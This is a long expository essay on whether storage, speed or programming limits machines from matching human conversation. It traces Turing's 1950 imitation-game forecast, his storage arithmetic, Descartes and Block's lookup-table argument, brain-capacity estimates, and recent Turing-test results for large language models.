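# Whether hardware capacity or programming difficulty limits machines matching human performance

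## Storage, speed and programme in Turing's 1950 paper

A computer can fall short of a person at some task because its hardware is too small or too slow, or because nobody has a program that does the job. Researchers have disagreed since the early years of electronic computing about which of these limits machines. If hardware is the limit, machines improve as fast as engineers can build bigger and faster ones, but if programming is the limit, progress depends on labour or ideas, and a faster computer may change very little.

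In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper for the philosophy journal *Mind*, the British mathematician Alan Turing held that machines did a narrow range of things only because they lacked storage, and that the remaining problem was mainly programming. Both claims rest on definitions from the first half of the paper and on a test of what "matching a person" means.

### The imitation game

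Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to pursue and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Later in the paper the other player is a man, and in the version now known as the Turing test the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Jack Copeland (2004), in his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing*, points out that the man-and-woman game is still needed because it supplies the error rate that the machine has to match.

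The contest is typed, so looks, voice and strength don't count, but the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's specimen questions ask for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong (105621 instead of 105721). A machine that could add the numbers at once would have to be programmed to answer slowly and make mistakes, so extra speed soon stops helping. Copeland also stresses that Turing offered a criterion of thinking and not a definition, since a machine could think and still lose if it didn't converse like a human.

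Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The machine would therefore have to fool at least three interrogators in ten. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that later writers often treat a figure near 70 per cent as the pass mark, although Turing set none.

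Turing was much less hopeful about a harder version of the test. In a BBC discussion in January 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Proudfoot takes the remark to refute the common story that Turing expected a machine to pass around 2000. The remark is compatible with his 1950 forecast, which concerns five minutes of questioning by an average interrogator who is still usually right.

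### Discrete states and universality

The 10^9 in the forecast needs a unit, which comes from Turing's account of what a digital computer is. He placed computers among the "discrete-state machines", which jump from one definite state to another with nothing in between that matters. His example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still. A lamp lights at one of the three positions. A small table describes the whole machine:

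| | Wheel at 1 | Wheel at 2 | Wheel at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position, lever off | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Next position, lever on | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lamp | dark | dark | lit |

Anyone who has the table and knows where the wheel started and what the lever did can predict everything that follows. Turing conceded that, strictly speaking, no such machine exists, since real wheels and switches move continuously. They can still be treated as moving in discrete steps because small errors in such a machine do not grow. He contrasted this with the universe at large, where shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

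A digital computer can do the predicting. Suppose a programmer stores the nine entries above and a number for the wheel's present position. Each second the computer reads the lever setting, looks up the next position, writes it over the old one and prints "lit" or "dark". Someone who saw only the printed reports could not tell the computer from the wheel. With a different table, the same computer mimics a different machine. Turing called computers universal because they can do this for any discrete-state machine, an idea that goes back to his 1936 work on computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* gives the modern parallel that any computer can run software that simulates another computer.

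A universal digital computer can mimic another machine only if it has enough storage, runs fast enough and is programmed afresh for that machine. Turing included these conditions when he restated his original question. He asked whether one particular digital computer, given adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and "an appropriate programme", could satisfactorily play the machine's part in the imitation game. Storage and speed together can be called hardware capacity, while programming difficulty is the difficulty of obtaining a programme that performs the task on the hardware available.

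Turing agreed that the nervous system, unlike a digital computer, is certainly not a discrete-state machine, because a small error in the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to the output. He argued that the interrogator could not exploit this difference. His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact results. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer when asked for π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find the two machines very hard to tell apart.

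That shows how a discrete-state machine could imitate one continuous machine, but Turing assumes that one could also imitate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as his underlying argument: the brain must somehow be organised for intelligence, and a finite discrete-state machine must be able to reproduce that organisation. If this assumption is false, even unlimited storage, speed and programming might not be enough. The dispute over which of them is lacking arises only among people who accept the assumption.

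### Measuring storage

Turing defined the storage capacity of a machine with N possible states as log₂ N, measured in bits. The three-state wheel he used as an example has a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The computer then running at Manchester had about 2^165,000 states, so its capacity was about 165,000 bits, or roughly 20 kilobytes.

The logarithm is there because states multiply when machines combine. Two of the wheels side by side have 3 × 3 = 9 states, and log₂ 9 is about 3.2, twice the capacity of one. Turing gave a bigger example: 100 sheets of paper, each with 50 lines of 30 decimal digits, hold 150,000 digits and can therefore be in 10^150,000 states. A decimal digit is worth about 3.32 bits, so the pile comes to nearly 500,000 bits, or about three Manchester machines. (He also itemised a Manchester store of magnetic tracks and electronic tubes that adds up to 174,380 bits,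 a little more than his round figure. Nothing in the argument depends on the difference.)

On this scale, the 10^9 bits in Turing's forecast are about 125 megabytes, roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester store. Capacity measures only how much a store can hold, so it is the same whether the store contains random digits or a working program.

### From instruction tables to neural networks

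In 1950 a program was a list of orders that a person had worked out in full. Turing explained it by comparison with a human computer, a clerk who calculates by following a book of rules. The machine's equivalent of the book is a "table of instructions" in its store. One part of the computer carries out single operations, and another ensures that it follows the instructions in the right order. In his sample instruction, 6809430217, the final 17 is the code for adding the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and leaving the result in 4302.

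Other instructions send the machine to a different place in the list, sometimes only if a certain position contains zero. These let a short list produce a long calculation, because the machine can repeat the same instructions until some condition holds. Turing compared this to a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning until her shoes are ready. She can ask him each day, or put up one notice in the hall and have him take it down once he has the shoes.

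The program sits in the same store as the numbers it works on, so a longer program needs more hardware. A ten-digit instruction takes about 33 bits, and a store the size of the Manchester machine's would hold around 5,000 instructions and nothing else. To make a machine copy a human computer at some complex operation, Turing wrote, the programmer has "to ask him how it is done" and translate the answer into instructions. This works for long division, but it is much less clear what anyone would answer if asked how they keep up a conversation.

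Most current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes out the answer for these. A neural network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers and passes one on. For example, a unit with inputs 1 and 0.5 might multiply the first by 0.8 and the second by −0.4, add the products, and then add 0.1, which makes 0.7. Many networks then apply a fixed rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero, before passing the number on. The numbers 0.8, −0.4 and 0.1 are the unit's parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next until training changes them.

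Training sets the parameters. Suppose the right output in this case was 1, so the unit fell short by 0.3. A training program moves each parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, here perhaps to 0.83, −0.385 and 0.13, and the output rises from 0.7 to about 0.77. A real training run repeats this over a huge number of examples, adjusting all the parameters together. People still write the training program, choose the layout of the network and collect the examples, but they do not choose the values of the parameters and often cannot say what a given one is for.

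The usual measure of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a fractional part. The unit above produced its output with two multiplications and two additions, or four FLOP. Training computation is the total number of FLOP used to set a network's parameters. It measures work, not speed, so a slow machine can reach the same total as a fast one by running longer.

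All of this fits within Turing's framework. A digital computer runs the network and holds the parameters in part of its store. Turing proposed trainable nets of logical components in an unpublished 1948 report. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes them as a forerunner of neural networks, though they lacked layers, and notes that he wanted to run them as programs on an ordinary computer. In the 1950 paper, he also wanted to allow for a machine that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because their method was largely experimental.

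Networks of this sort have now met Turing's forecast that interrogators would make the right identification no more than 70 per cent of the time. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time and then pick the human. Participants picked GPT-4.5, a network that OpenAI trained to produce text, 73 per cent of the time when it had a written instruction to adopt a humanlike persona, so they were right in only 27 per cent of cases. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the figure for GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent without the persona instruction. Interrogators were then right 64 per cent of the time, which is still within Turing's limit. Moving between the two conditions required changing only the instruction, not the hardware or the network's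 parameters.

The result came about twenty-five years after Turing's date and needed more storage than he allowed. Another network in the study, LLaMa-3.1-405B, has 405 billion parameters, which even at one bit each would need about 400 times the 10^9 bits he allowed. The test was also fairly easy, since interrogators chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the human 23 per cent of the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* observes that a perfect imitation of a person should score 50 per cent, so a score of 73 per cent probably owes something to interrogators' mistaken ideas of how people chat. The researchers repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, but these were still more limited than the unrestricted questioning Turing had in mind in 1952.

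### Which requirement is missing, and whether they are separate

Which of the three requirements (storage, speed and programme) is unmet is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between tasks and change from one decade to the next. In 1950, Turing thought that engineers would supply the storage, that machines were probably already fast enough, and that people still lacked the programme.

Turing's list of three requirements leaves open whether hardware and programming are independent. In 1956 the American computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described a machine that stores a response to every possible input, with the earlier conversation counted as part of the input. Copeland discusses it as an objection to the Turing test, since a machine that only looks things up presumably does not think. The example also shows that, with unlimited storage, the program could be reduced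 to a search through a list. Somebody would still have to fill in sensible replies, and the list would be enormous. An interrogator typing 500 characters from a set of 30 could send more than 10^738 different messages, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

In the 1952 broadcast, the mathematician Max Newman, Turing's colleague at Manchester, said it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that analysed every possible variation of a chess game and found the best move, but the machine would need thousands of millions of years to run it. Turing replied that this "time factor" was the one question that would involve "all the real technical difficulty".

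This seems inconsistent with Turing's view that the problem was mainly one of programming, unless the hard part of programming is finding a programme that fits the store and finishes in time. On that reading, Newman's routine is useless on the Manchester computer but would be good on a sufficiently fast one. Whether a programme is appropriate then depends on the hardware, and saying that the hardware was sufficient in 1950 means that an adequate programme could be written for a machine of that size, even if nobody has found one.

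## Why Turing equated variety of behaviour with storage capacity

Turing linked variety of behaviour to storage capacity while answering objections in his 1950 paper. Under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities", he described critics who would grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but name one thing that no machine will ever do. His examples included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, using words properly and having "as much diversity of behaviour as a man". He answered several of these separately. He replied that the complaint that a machine cannot have much diversity of behaviour is "just a way of saying ...".

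Turing thought that people rarely argued for their claims about what machines could not do and had mostly generalised from experience. Someone who has seen thousands of machines has seen ugly things that serve one narrow purpose, are useless for a slightly different one and vary little in what they do, and naturally concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this with English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the supposed limits to the very small storage capacity of most machines, and noted that until fairly recently a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare.

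Turing made this claim informally. He assumed that the idea of storage capacity could extend to machines that do not move in discrete steps, and said that the exact definition did not matter because he claimed no mathematical accuracy. For digital computers, however, the claim can be stated exactly, and only part of it is true.

### Descartes on the occasions of life

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes had argued that no machine could behave in enough different ways to pass for a person. He imagined machines that looked like people and copied their actions as closely as practicable, and he gave two tests for telling them from real people. One test was language. Descartes thought a machine might utter words, and even ask what someone wanted when touched in one place and cry out in pain when touched in another. But it would never arrange words in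 different ways to answer whatever people said to it, which even the dullest person can do.

Descartes's other test was action in general. A machine might do some things better than any human, as a clock does in keeping time, but it would fail at others. He called reason a "universal instrument", available on every occasion, whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. He concluded that it was "morally impossible" for any machine to have enough different parts to act in all the occurrences of life as reason enables people to.

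Descartes used "morally impossible" to mean impossible for practical purposes, so his argument is about quantity. Someone could answer it by showing how to fit enough arrangements into a machine of reasonable size. Abramson (2011) argues in *Descartes' influence on Turing* that Turing probably knew of Descartes' language test. Turing's account of computers contains an answer to the argument, whether or not he had the test in mind.

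Turing equated variety of behaviour with storage capacity partly because digital computers are universal. In the machine that Descartes imagined, each action has its own mechanism, perhaps one for a greeting and another for a cry. In a digital computer, the arrangement for each action is a pattern in the store, and the same circuits carry out whatever table of instructions they find there. The number of possible patterns also grows much faster than the number of parts. If every action needs a separate part, a million actions need a million parts, but twenty on-off switches have 2^20 joint settings, slightly more than a million, and each further switch doubles the number. The Manchester computer's store had about 10^50,000 settings, far more than enough for a different one in each of the roughly 2.5 billion seconds of an eighty-year life.

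That answers Descartes's point about numbers, but it does not show that any of those settings would make a computer reply sensibly. A universal computer will carry out any table of instructions, including a useless one, whereas Descartes described reason as finding a suitable response to a new occasion.

### From states to ways of responding

Turing did not spell out how diversity depends on storage, but his account of discrete-state machines supplies the premises:

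1. A machine with a storage capacity of S bits has 2^S states. This follows from the definition of capacity.
2. The machine's present state and its future inputs together fix everything it will do.
3. Each state therefore fixes one way of responding, meaning one series of outputs for every possible series of inputs.
4. The machine therefore has at most 2^S different ways of responding.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which implies that the past can affect what a machine does only by affecting its present state. Dresner, in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior*, finds this idea in Turing's 1936 paper, where a machine reads one symbol at a time and "can effectively remember" earlier ones by changing its internal condition. On Dresner's reading, remembering a symbol just means that having read it affects what the machine does later. If two different conversations leave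 a computer in the same state, it will continue in the same way after both. A ten-bit store can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 pasts.

Turing's clicking wheel has three states and three ways of responding, so it reaches the limit exactly. With the lever off, a wheel that starts at position 1 gives dark, dark, lit; one that starts at 2 gives dark, lit, dark; and one that starts at 3 gives lit, dark, dark. A wheel with six positions that lights the lamp at the third and sixth has a capacity of 2.6 bits instead of 1.6, but nobody watching the lamp could tell the two wheels apart. Doubling the number of states has added no behaviour, so the number of states sets only the maximum number of ways a machine can respond.

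A computer's possible states include every program that would fit in its store, so 2^S is an upper limit on the total number of behaviours across all those programs. While one program runs unchanged, only the rest of the store can vary.

Machines with a random element and machines that can write notes outside themselves need separate treatment. Turing allowed computers to have a random element, such as an instruction to throw a die and store the result. The state of such a computer fixes only the probabilities of its outputs, so storage capacity limits the number of different sets of probabilities. Turing's 1936 machines could write outside themselves, since they had a finite number of internal conditions and an unlimited paper tape. Dresner points out that in 1936 Turing identified the memory with the internal conditions, while later writers usually identify it with the tape. The storage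 argument has to count the tape as storage, because a machine with very few internal conditions can behave in an unlimited number of ways if it has unlimited paper.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby later called the same measure "variety". In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he defined the variety of a set as the number of distinguishable things in it, or the base-two logarithm of that number, measured in bits. A pack of 52 playing cards has a variety of log₂ 52, or 5.7 bits. (The roboticist Hans Moravec had a similar quantity in mind in 1976 when he wrote of a system's "total potential variety".) Ashby's term applies to any set, so it can describe both a machine's states and its behaviours. By the argument above, the variety of a machine's behaviour cannot exceed the variety of its states.

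Ashby also gave a reason for wanting variety. Suppose eight different disturbances can hit a system, and no single response gives the same result for two of them. A regulator with only two responses can at best reduce the eight possible results to four. This is close to Descartes's point that a machine needs enough arrangements for the occasions it will meet. But Ashby's argument sets only a minimum, since a regulator with plenty of responses can still produce the wrong ones.

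### More states, duller behaviour

Storage capacity sets an upper limit on the variety of a machine's behaviour, but Turing treated the two as the same thing when he wrote that a lack of diversity is "just" a lack of storage. A machine can have the maximum variety its storage allows and still do almost nothing. Suppose that all 165,000 bits of the Manchester store hold a single number. Each press of a button adds one to it, and a bell rings when the number passes its maximum and returns to zero. Each of the counter's 2^165,000 states gives different behaviour, because each requires a different number of presses before the bell rings. The counter therefore has as many ways of responding as a machine of its size can have.

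Ashby remarked that variety depends on how finely the observer can discriminate, which helps explain the counter. An interrogator who presses the button once a second for five minutes can distinguish only 301 cases, because the bell either rings at one of the 300 presses or does not ring. That is about eight bits of visible variety from a store of 165,000 bits, and from nearly every starting point the interrogator would hear nothing.

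The number of different outputs is no better a measure. A typewriter has hardly any states, but it can produce any text in the language because the variation comes from the typist. The philosopher Ned Block makes a similar point with a two-way radio in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). If an intelligent person is at the other end, the radio will emit a sensible reply to anything, but the ability to reply sensibly belongs to the person, not the radio.

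Turing used one of his own programs to answer a different objection, that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He replied that failing to find the laws of someone's behaviour does not show that there are none. His program, which ran on the Manchester computer and used only 1,000 units of storage, took in a sixteen-figure number and answered with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried.

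Trying all of the roughly 10^16 numbers at two seconds each would take over 600 million years, and a full list of the answers would fill about 5 × 10^17 bits. To an observer, this small program is far more varied than the giant counter, so the contents of the store matter at least as much as its size. But the program is no use in conversation either, because its replies look random. Later in the paper, Turing wrote that most of the programs people can put into a machine make it do something senseless or apparently random. He suggested that intelligent behaviour presumably departs only slightly from the complete discipline of ordinary computation, without becoming random or falling into "pointless repetitive loops" like the counter's. A computer therefore needs storage to behave in varied ways at all, but more storage does not by itself make the variety useful.

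### What a lookup table costs

Shannon and McCarthy's lookup table relies almost entirely on storage. For messages of 500 characters from an alphabet of 30, it needs about 10^739 entries. But any one of those messages takes only 500 × log₂ 30, or about 2,450 bits, which would fit easily into the Manchester store. Those bits give the computer a separate state for every message, so the limit of 2^S does not prevent it from telling the messages apart. The table is enormous because it also holds a separately chosen reply to each one.

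Block worked out a version for a whole conversation. He imagined a team of programmers listing every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

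Block thought that this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer would have thought of any good joke it made. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami replied that the problem is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. They disagree about what intelligence is, which does not affect how much storage the machine would need.

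Block estimated that the machine would need to store 10^1500 conversations. He started from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, assumed ("utterly arbitrarily", he admitted) that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's test. He also described a smaller machine that stores its replies as a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point. If the interrogator writes 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree has about (10^15)^50, or 10^750, paths, which is still far more than any machine we could build would be able to store.

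This did not matter for Block's purposes, because he needed the machine only to be logically possible. He wrote that its whole point is "to substitute memory for intelligence". He thought a smaller version might be physically possible, with a vocabulary of, say, 850 words and some of the tricks in Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA, but he conceded that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

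But no team could write 10^750 sensible replies by hand, and anyone with a program that could generate them would not need the table.

Arithmetic shows how much storage a method can save compared with a table of answers. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of two five-figure numbers. A table of all such sums would have about 10^10 entries of up to six digits, or some 2 × 10^11 bits, more than a million times the capacity of the Manchester machine. A schoolchild's method needs only the hundred sums of two single digits, a rule for carrying and a few instructions. It takes more steps than a table lookup but fits into a few thousand bits at most. For ten-figure numbers the table would need 10^20 entries, while the method would hardly change.

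The storage that a behaviour requires therefore depends on the program that produces it. We can remove this dependence by considering only the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Mathematicians call the length of that program the Kolmogorov complexity, and they have proved that no general procedure can calculate it. Some behaviours also have no short program. There are at most 2^1000, or about 10^301, programs of exactly 1,000 bits, while the number of possible tables that assign a sixteen-figure answer to every sixteen-figure number has more than 10^17 digits, so almost none of those tables could come from a program that small. If a brain of finite size produces human conversation by processes that a computer could reproduce, then conversation must have a program much shorter than a table of all its possible responses.

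Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, described the task of intelligence as averting an exponential explosion of search. Block considered adding this to the definition of intelligence to exclude his machine, but objected that the requirement is ambiguous. Some variant of his machine might qualify if intelligence only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and human beings might not qualify if it has to avoid the explosion altogether. On Newell and Simon's description, fitting the behaviour into the available hardware is a large part of the programming.

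Block's other imaginary machines fall between the table and a practical program. One would simulate a particular person by calculating the movements of every elementary particle in the body. Because a human body contains very roughly 10^28 atoms, this machine would also be far too large to build, though vastly smaller than the table. Unlike the table, it would not have to grow with the length of the conversation, because it could keep solving the same equations. Block thought that a machine that simulated the person's neurons would be closer to physical possibility, and one that simulated the person's psychological mechanisms closer still. Each would presumably need less storage than the one before, but its programmers would need a theory of the brain or the mind that nobody had.

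### Variety and appropriateness

The critics could reply that their complaint was about whether a machine's behaviour suits the occasion, not how many different things it can do. People say different things on different occasions because the occasions call for them, and Descartes's machine fails because it cannot reply to the point. Turing himself says the critics had seen machines that were useless for a slightly different purpose, which is a complaint about usefulness. He may have been answering the remark about diversity literally, since his list has "use words properly" as a separate item. Even so, "as much diversity of behaviour as a man" most naturally means the sort of diversity that people have, which neither the counter nor the sixteen-figure program has at all.

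The strength of Turing's reply depends on why the critic doubts machines. It works well against someone who argues from experience, because machines with tiny stores are poor evidence about machines with large ones. It also answers Descartes's worry that there could never be enough arrangements. It is much weaker against someone who thinks nobody will find the right arrangement. By 2000, an ordinary home computer had a disc of several gigabytes, well over the 10^9 bits in Turing's forecast, but nobody had a program that let it keep up its side of a five-minute conversation.

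Turing's claim is partly right, because a machine with too little storage cannot behave in varied ways, whatever program it runs. But how much storage is enough depends on how compactly someone can write the program. Turing had no program for conversation when he wrote the paper, so any estimate he gave of the storage it would need had to include a guess about how compact it would be.

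## How much storage and speed human performance needs

### Turing's figures

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He wrote that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and he favored the lower values. He believed that people used only a very small fraction of this for the higher types of thinking and that most of it probably held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits to play the imitation game satisfactorily, "at any rate against a blind man".

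Turing specified a blind opponent because a machine facing one would not need to store visual impressions. A sighted interrogator might ask whether a lemon is a brighter yellow than a banana, and a machine with no record of how things look could be exposed by its answer. Subtracting the visual store gives only a very rough estimate. The resulting 10^9 bits is a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain and a millionth of the highest, so the figure depends heavily on Turing's preference for the low end, for which he gave no reason.

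For comparison, he put the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits, or 250 million characters at eight bits each. His machine's 10^9 bits would hold about half of that, less whatever the program took up. Most people who can keep up a conversation haven't memorised half an encyclopaedia, but they know a great deal that no encyclopaedia prints, such as how long it takes to get dressed. The comparison illustrates the size of 10^9 bits, but it doesn't show that conversation needs that much.

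Turing thought engineers could build a store of 10^7 bits with the techniques of 1950. That was about 60 times the capacity of the Manchester machine and a hundredth of what he expected the imitation game to need. Engineers would have to double capacity every seven or eight years to get from 10^7 bits to that amount in fifty years.

In a 1951 talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that imitating the human brain would probably take a machine "at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer". If he was still using the 1950 paper's figure of 165,000 bits for that computer, this comes to about 1.65 × 10^7 bits, or two megabytes, a sixtieth of his figure for the game. The new figure is only a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one. But it makes the goal seem much closer, since it is less than twice the capacity he had already called practicable. It is also surprisingly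 low for a machine that imitates a brain, since he had estimated the brain's capacity at 10^10 bits or more.

Turing was more consistent about speed. In 1950 he thought machines probably did not need to be any faster, and in 1951 he said that existing computers might well be fast enough but probably lacked the storage. He reasoned that the machine parts most like nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which left a "margin of safety" for losses of speed elsewhere.

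The thousandfold speed margin is smaller than it looks, because nerve cells all work at the same time, while the Manchester computer carried out one instruction after another. A component that did the work of a thousand nerve cells, one at a time, would have no speed advantage left, and the brain has tens of billions of cells. Turing did not propose to copy the brain cell by cell, so he could still have been right that machines were fast enough.

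### What people remember and what the brain could hold

Later researchers knew far more about the brain than Turing did, but their methods still give answers that differ by several orders of magnitude. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used behavioural experiments in which people read text or studied pictures and later tried to recall or recognise them. He estimated from the results how fast information enters long-term memory, then extended that rate over a lifetime. Such calculations give fairly modest totals. Someone who retained one bit for every waking second, sixteen hours a day for seventy years, would accumulate about 1.5 × 10^9 bits, which is close to Turing's figure for the game.

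Counting synapses gives a much larger estimate. Synapses are the junctions through which nerve cells affect one another, and learning changes their strength. The brain has very roughly 10^14 of them. If each synapse could only be strong or weak, it would store one bit, for a total of 10^14 bits. If each had 32 distinguishable strengths, it would store five bits, bringing the total to 5 × 10^14. Even the smaller total is nearly 70,000 times the estimate based on retaining one bit per second.

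Both calculations could be correct, because they measure different things. The synapse count measures the most the brain could hold, which is how Turing defined storage capacity, while a memory test measures what people can produce on request. Several synapses may store the same thing, and many serve sight, balance or movement, which memory tests barely measure. By contrast, memory tests miss things that people know but the experimenter never asks about, such as the grammar of their own language. Memory tests seem closer to what the imitation game requires, since the interrogator also sees only what a player produces. A machine might still need more storage than these tests indicate, because it may not store knowledge efficiently.

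Estimates of the brain's speed vary for similar reasons. Moravec based his on the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job engineers partly understood. Its cells detect edges and movement before any signal leaves the eye, much as robot-vision programs do with images. Moravec counted the computer operations needed to match the retina and multiplied by how many times larger the brain is. In 1976 he had estimated that existing computers fell short by a factor of about a million, and he raised his estimate of the brain's speed in *Mind Children* (1988) and again in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998).

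Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain can give very different estimates. Retinal cells are small and tightly packed, so scaling by weight gives a much higher answer than scaling by the number of cells. Either way, the estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work per gram or per cell as the retina, which may not be true of the parts that handle language.

Joseph Carlsmith compared this approach with several others in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. One adds up the work of the brain's parts. If 10^14 synapses each pass on one signal a second, and a computer can reproduce the effect of a signal with one operation, then matching the brain takes 10^14 operations a second. If the signals come ten times as often and each takes a hundred operations to reproduce,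 because more of the cell's chemistry matters, the estimate rises to 10^17. Another method starts from the energy the brain uses and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit.

The main question is how much of the brain's machinery a computer would have to reproduce. Someone who adds up synapses assumes that the computer must do the equivalent of each synapse's work, whereas Moravec requires only that it produce the same result, by any method. A more efficient vision program would therefore lower Moravec's estimate even if no one learned anything new about the brain.

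### The forecast in practice

Turing thought the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would be to wait until the end of the century and do the experiment. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full results of an experiment with GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a service that finds participants for online studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human the interrogator had to identify. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

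The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with minimal instructions, and again with the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, served as baselines. They also ran a fifteen-minute version with 205 more people from Prolific, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. A machine meets Turing's forecast if that figure is at least 30 per cent.

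| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28 | 42 | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal instructions | 26 | 47 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17 | 25 | – |

With a persona, the newer models clear 30 per cent easily. Without one, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both fall slightly short among the undergraduates.

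Turing's forecast is hard to use as a storage requirement, because the storage needed to "play the game" depends on how hard the game is. ELIZA's rules and script would fill a tiny fraction of 10^9 bits, yet it scored 27 per cent with the Prolific group, within three points of Turing's threshold. Jones and Bergen found that some interrogators judged it human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. When interrogators had fifteen minutes, ELIZA dropped to 17 per cent, while LLaMa with a persona still scored above 50 per cent.

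Other experiments have had mixed results. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) followed Turing's instructions for three players as closely as possible and found only one participant who misidentified the machine. Participants took more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin and colleagues suggested that short time limits explained the positive results elsewhere. The fifteen-minute games count against that explanation. Differences between the models may explain more of the disagreement, since Temtsin and colleagues used the older GPT-4, and Jones and Bergen note that participants in earlier three-party tests detected older models more than 90 per cent of the time.

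In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) removed the time limit. They ran their test in Finnish and expected the machine to fail, because training data contain much less Finnish than English. Each of 36 judges questioned ChatGPT 5.2 and another participant in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but only two of the 23 interim assessments that explicitly relied on it were correct.

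The Finnish machine had some help, since it knew how long the human's answer was and matched it. The sample was also small. Judges who were right 60 per cent of the time in the long run could easily give 17 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so the result does not show that the machine was indistinguishable from a person.

Results from other formats fall between these. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players paired with a model identified it correctly only 60 per cent of the time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models, in which participants sometimes mistook models for humans.

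### The size and speed of a machine that passed

Of the three models that passed, LLaMa-3.1-405B is the most useful for checking Turing's figure, because OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Jones and Bergen used a hosted copy of the model and did not state how many bits it used per parameter. If it used 16, its 405 billion parameters took up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, or 810 gigabytes, which is about 6,500 times Turing's 10^9 and near the middle of his range for the brain. At eight bits, the total would be half as large.

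Nearly all of this storage holds the parameters, and the conversation itself takes up almost none. Even in the fifteen-minute version, a typical conversation had 22 messages. At 300 characters each and eight bits per character, these would take up at most 53,000 bits, a third of the Manchester store.

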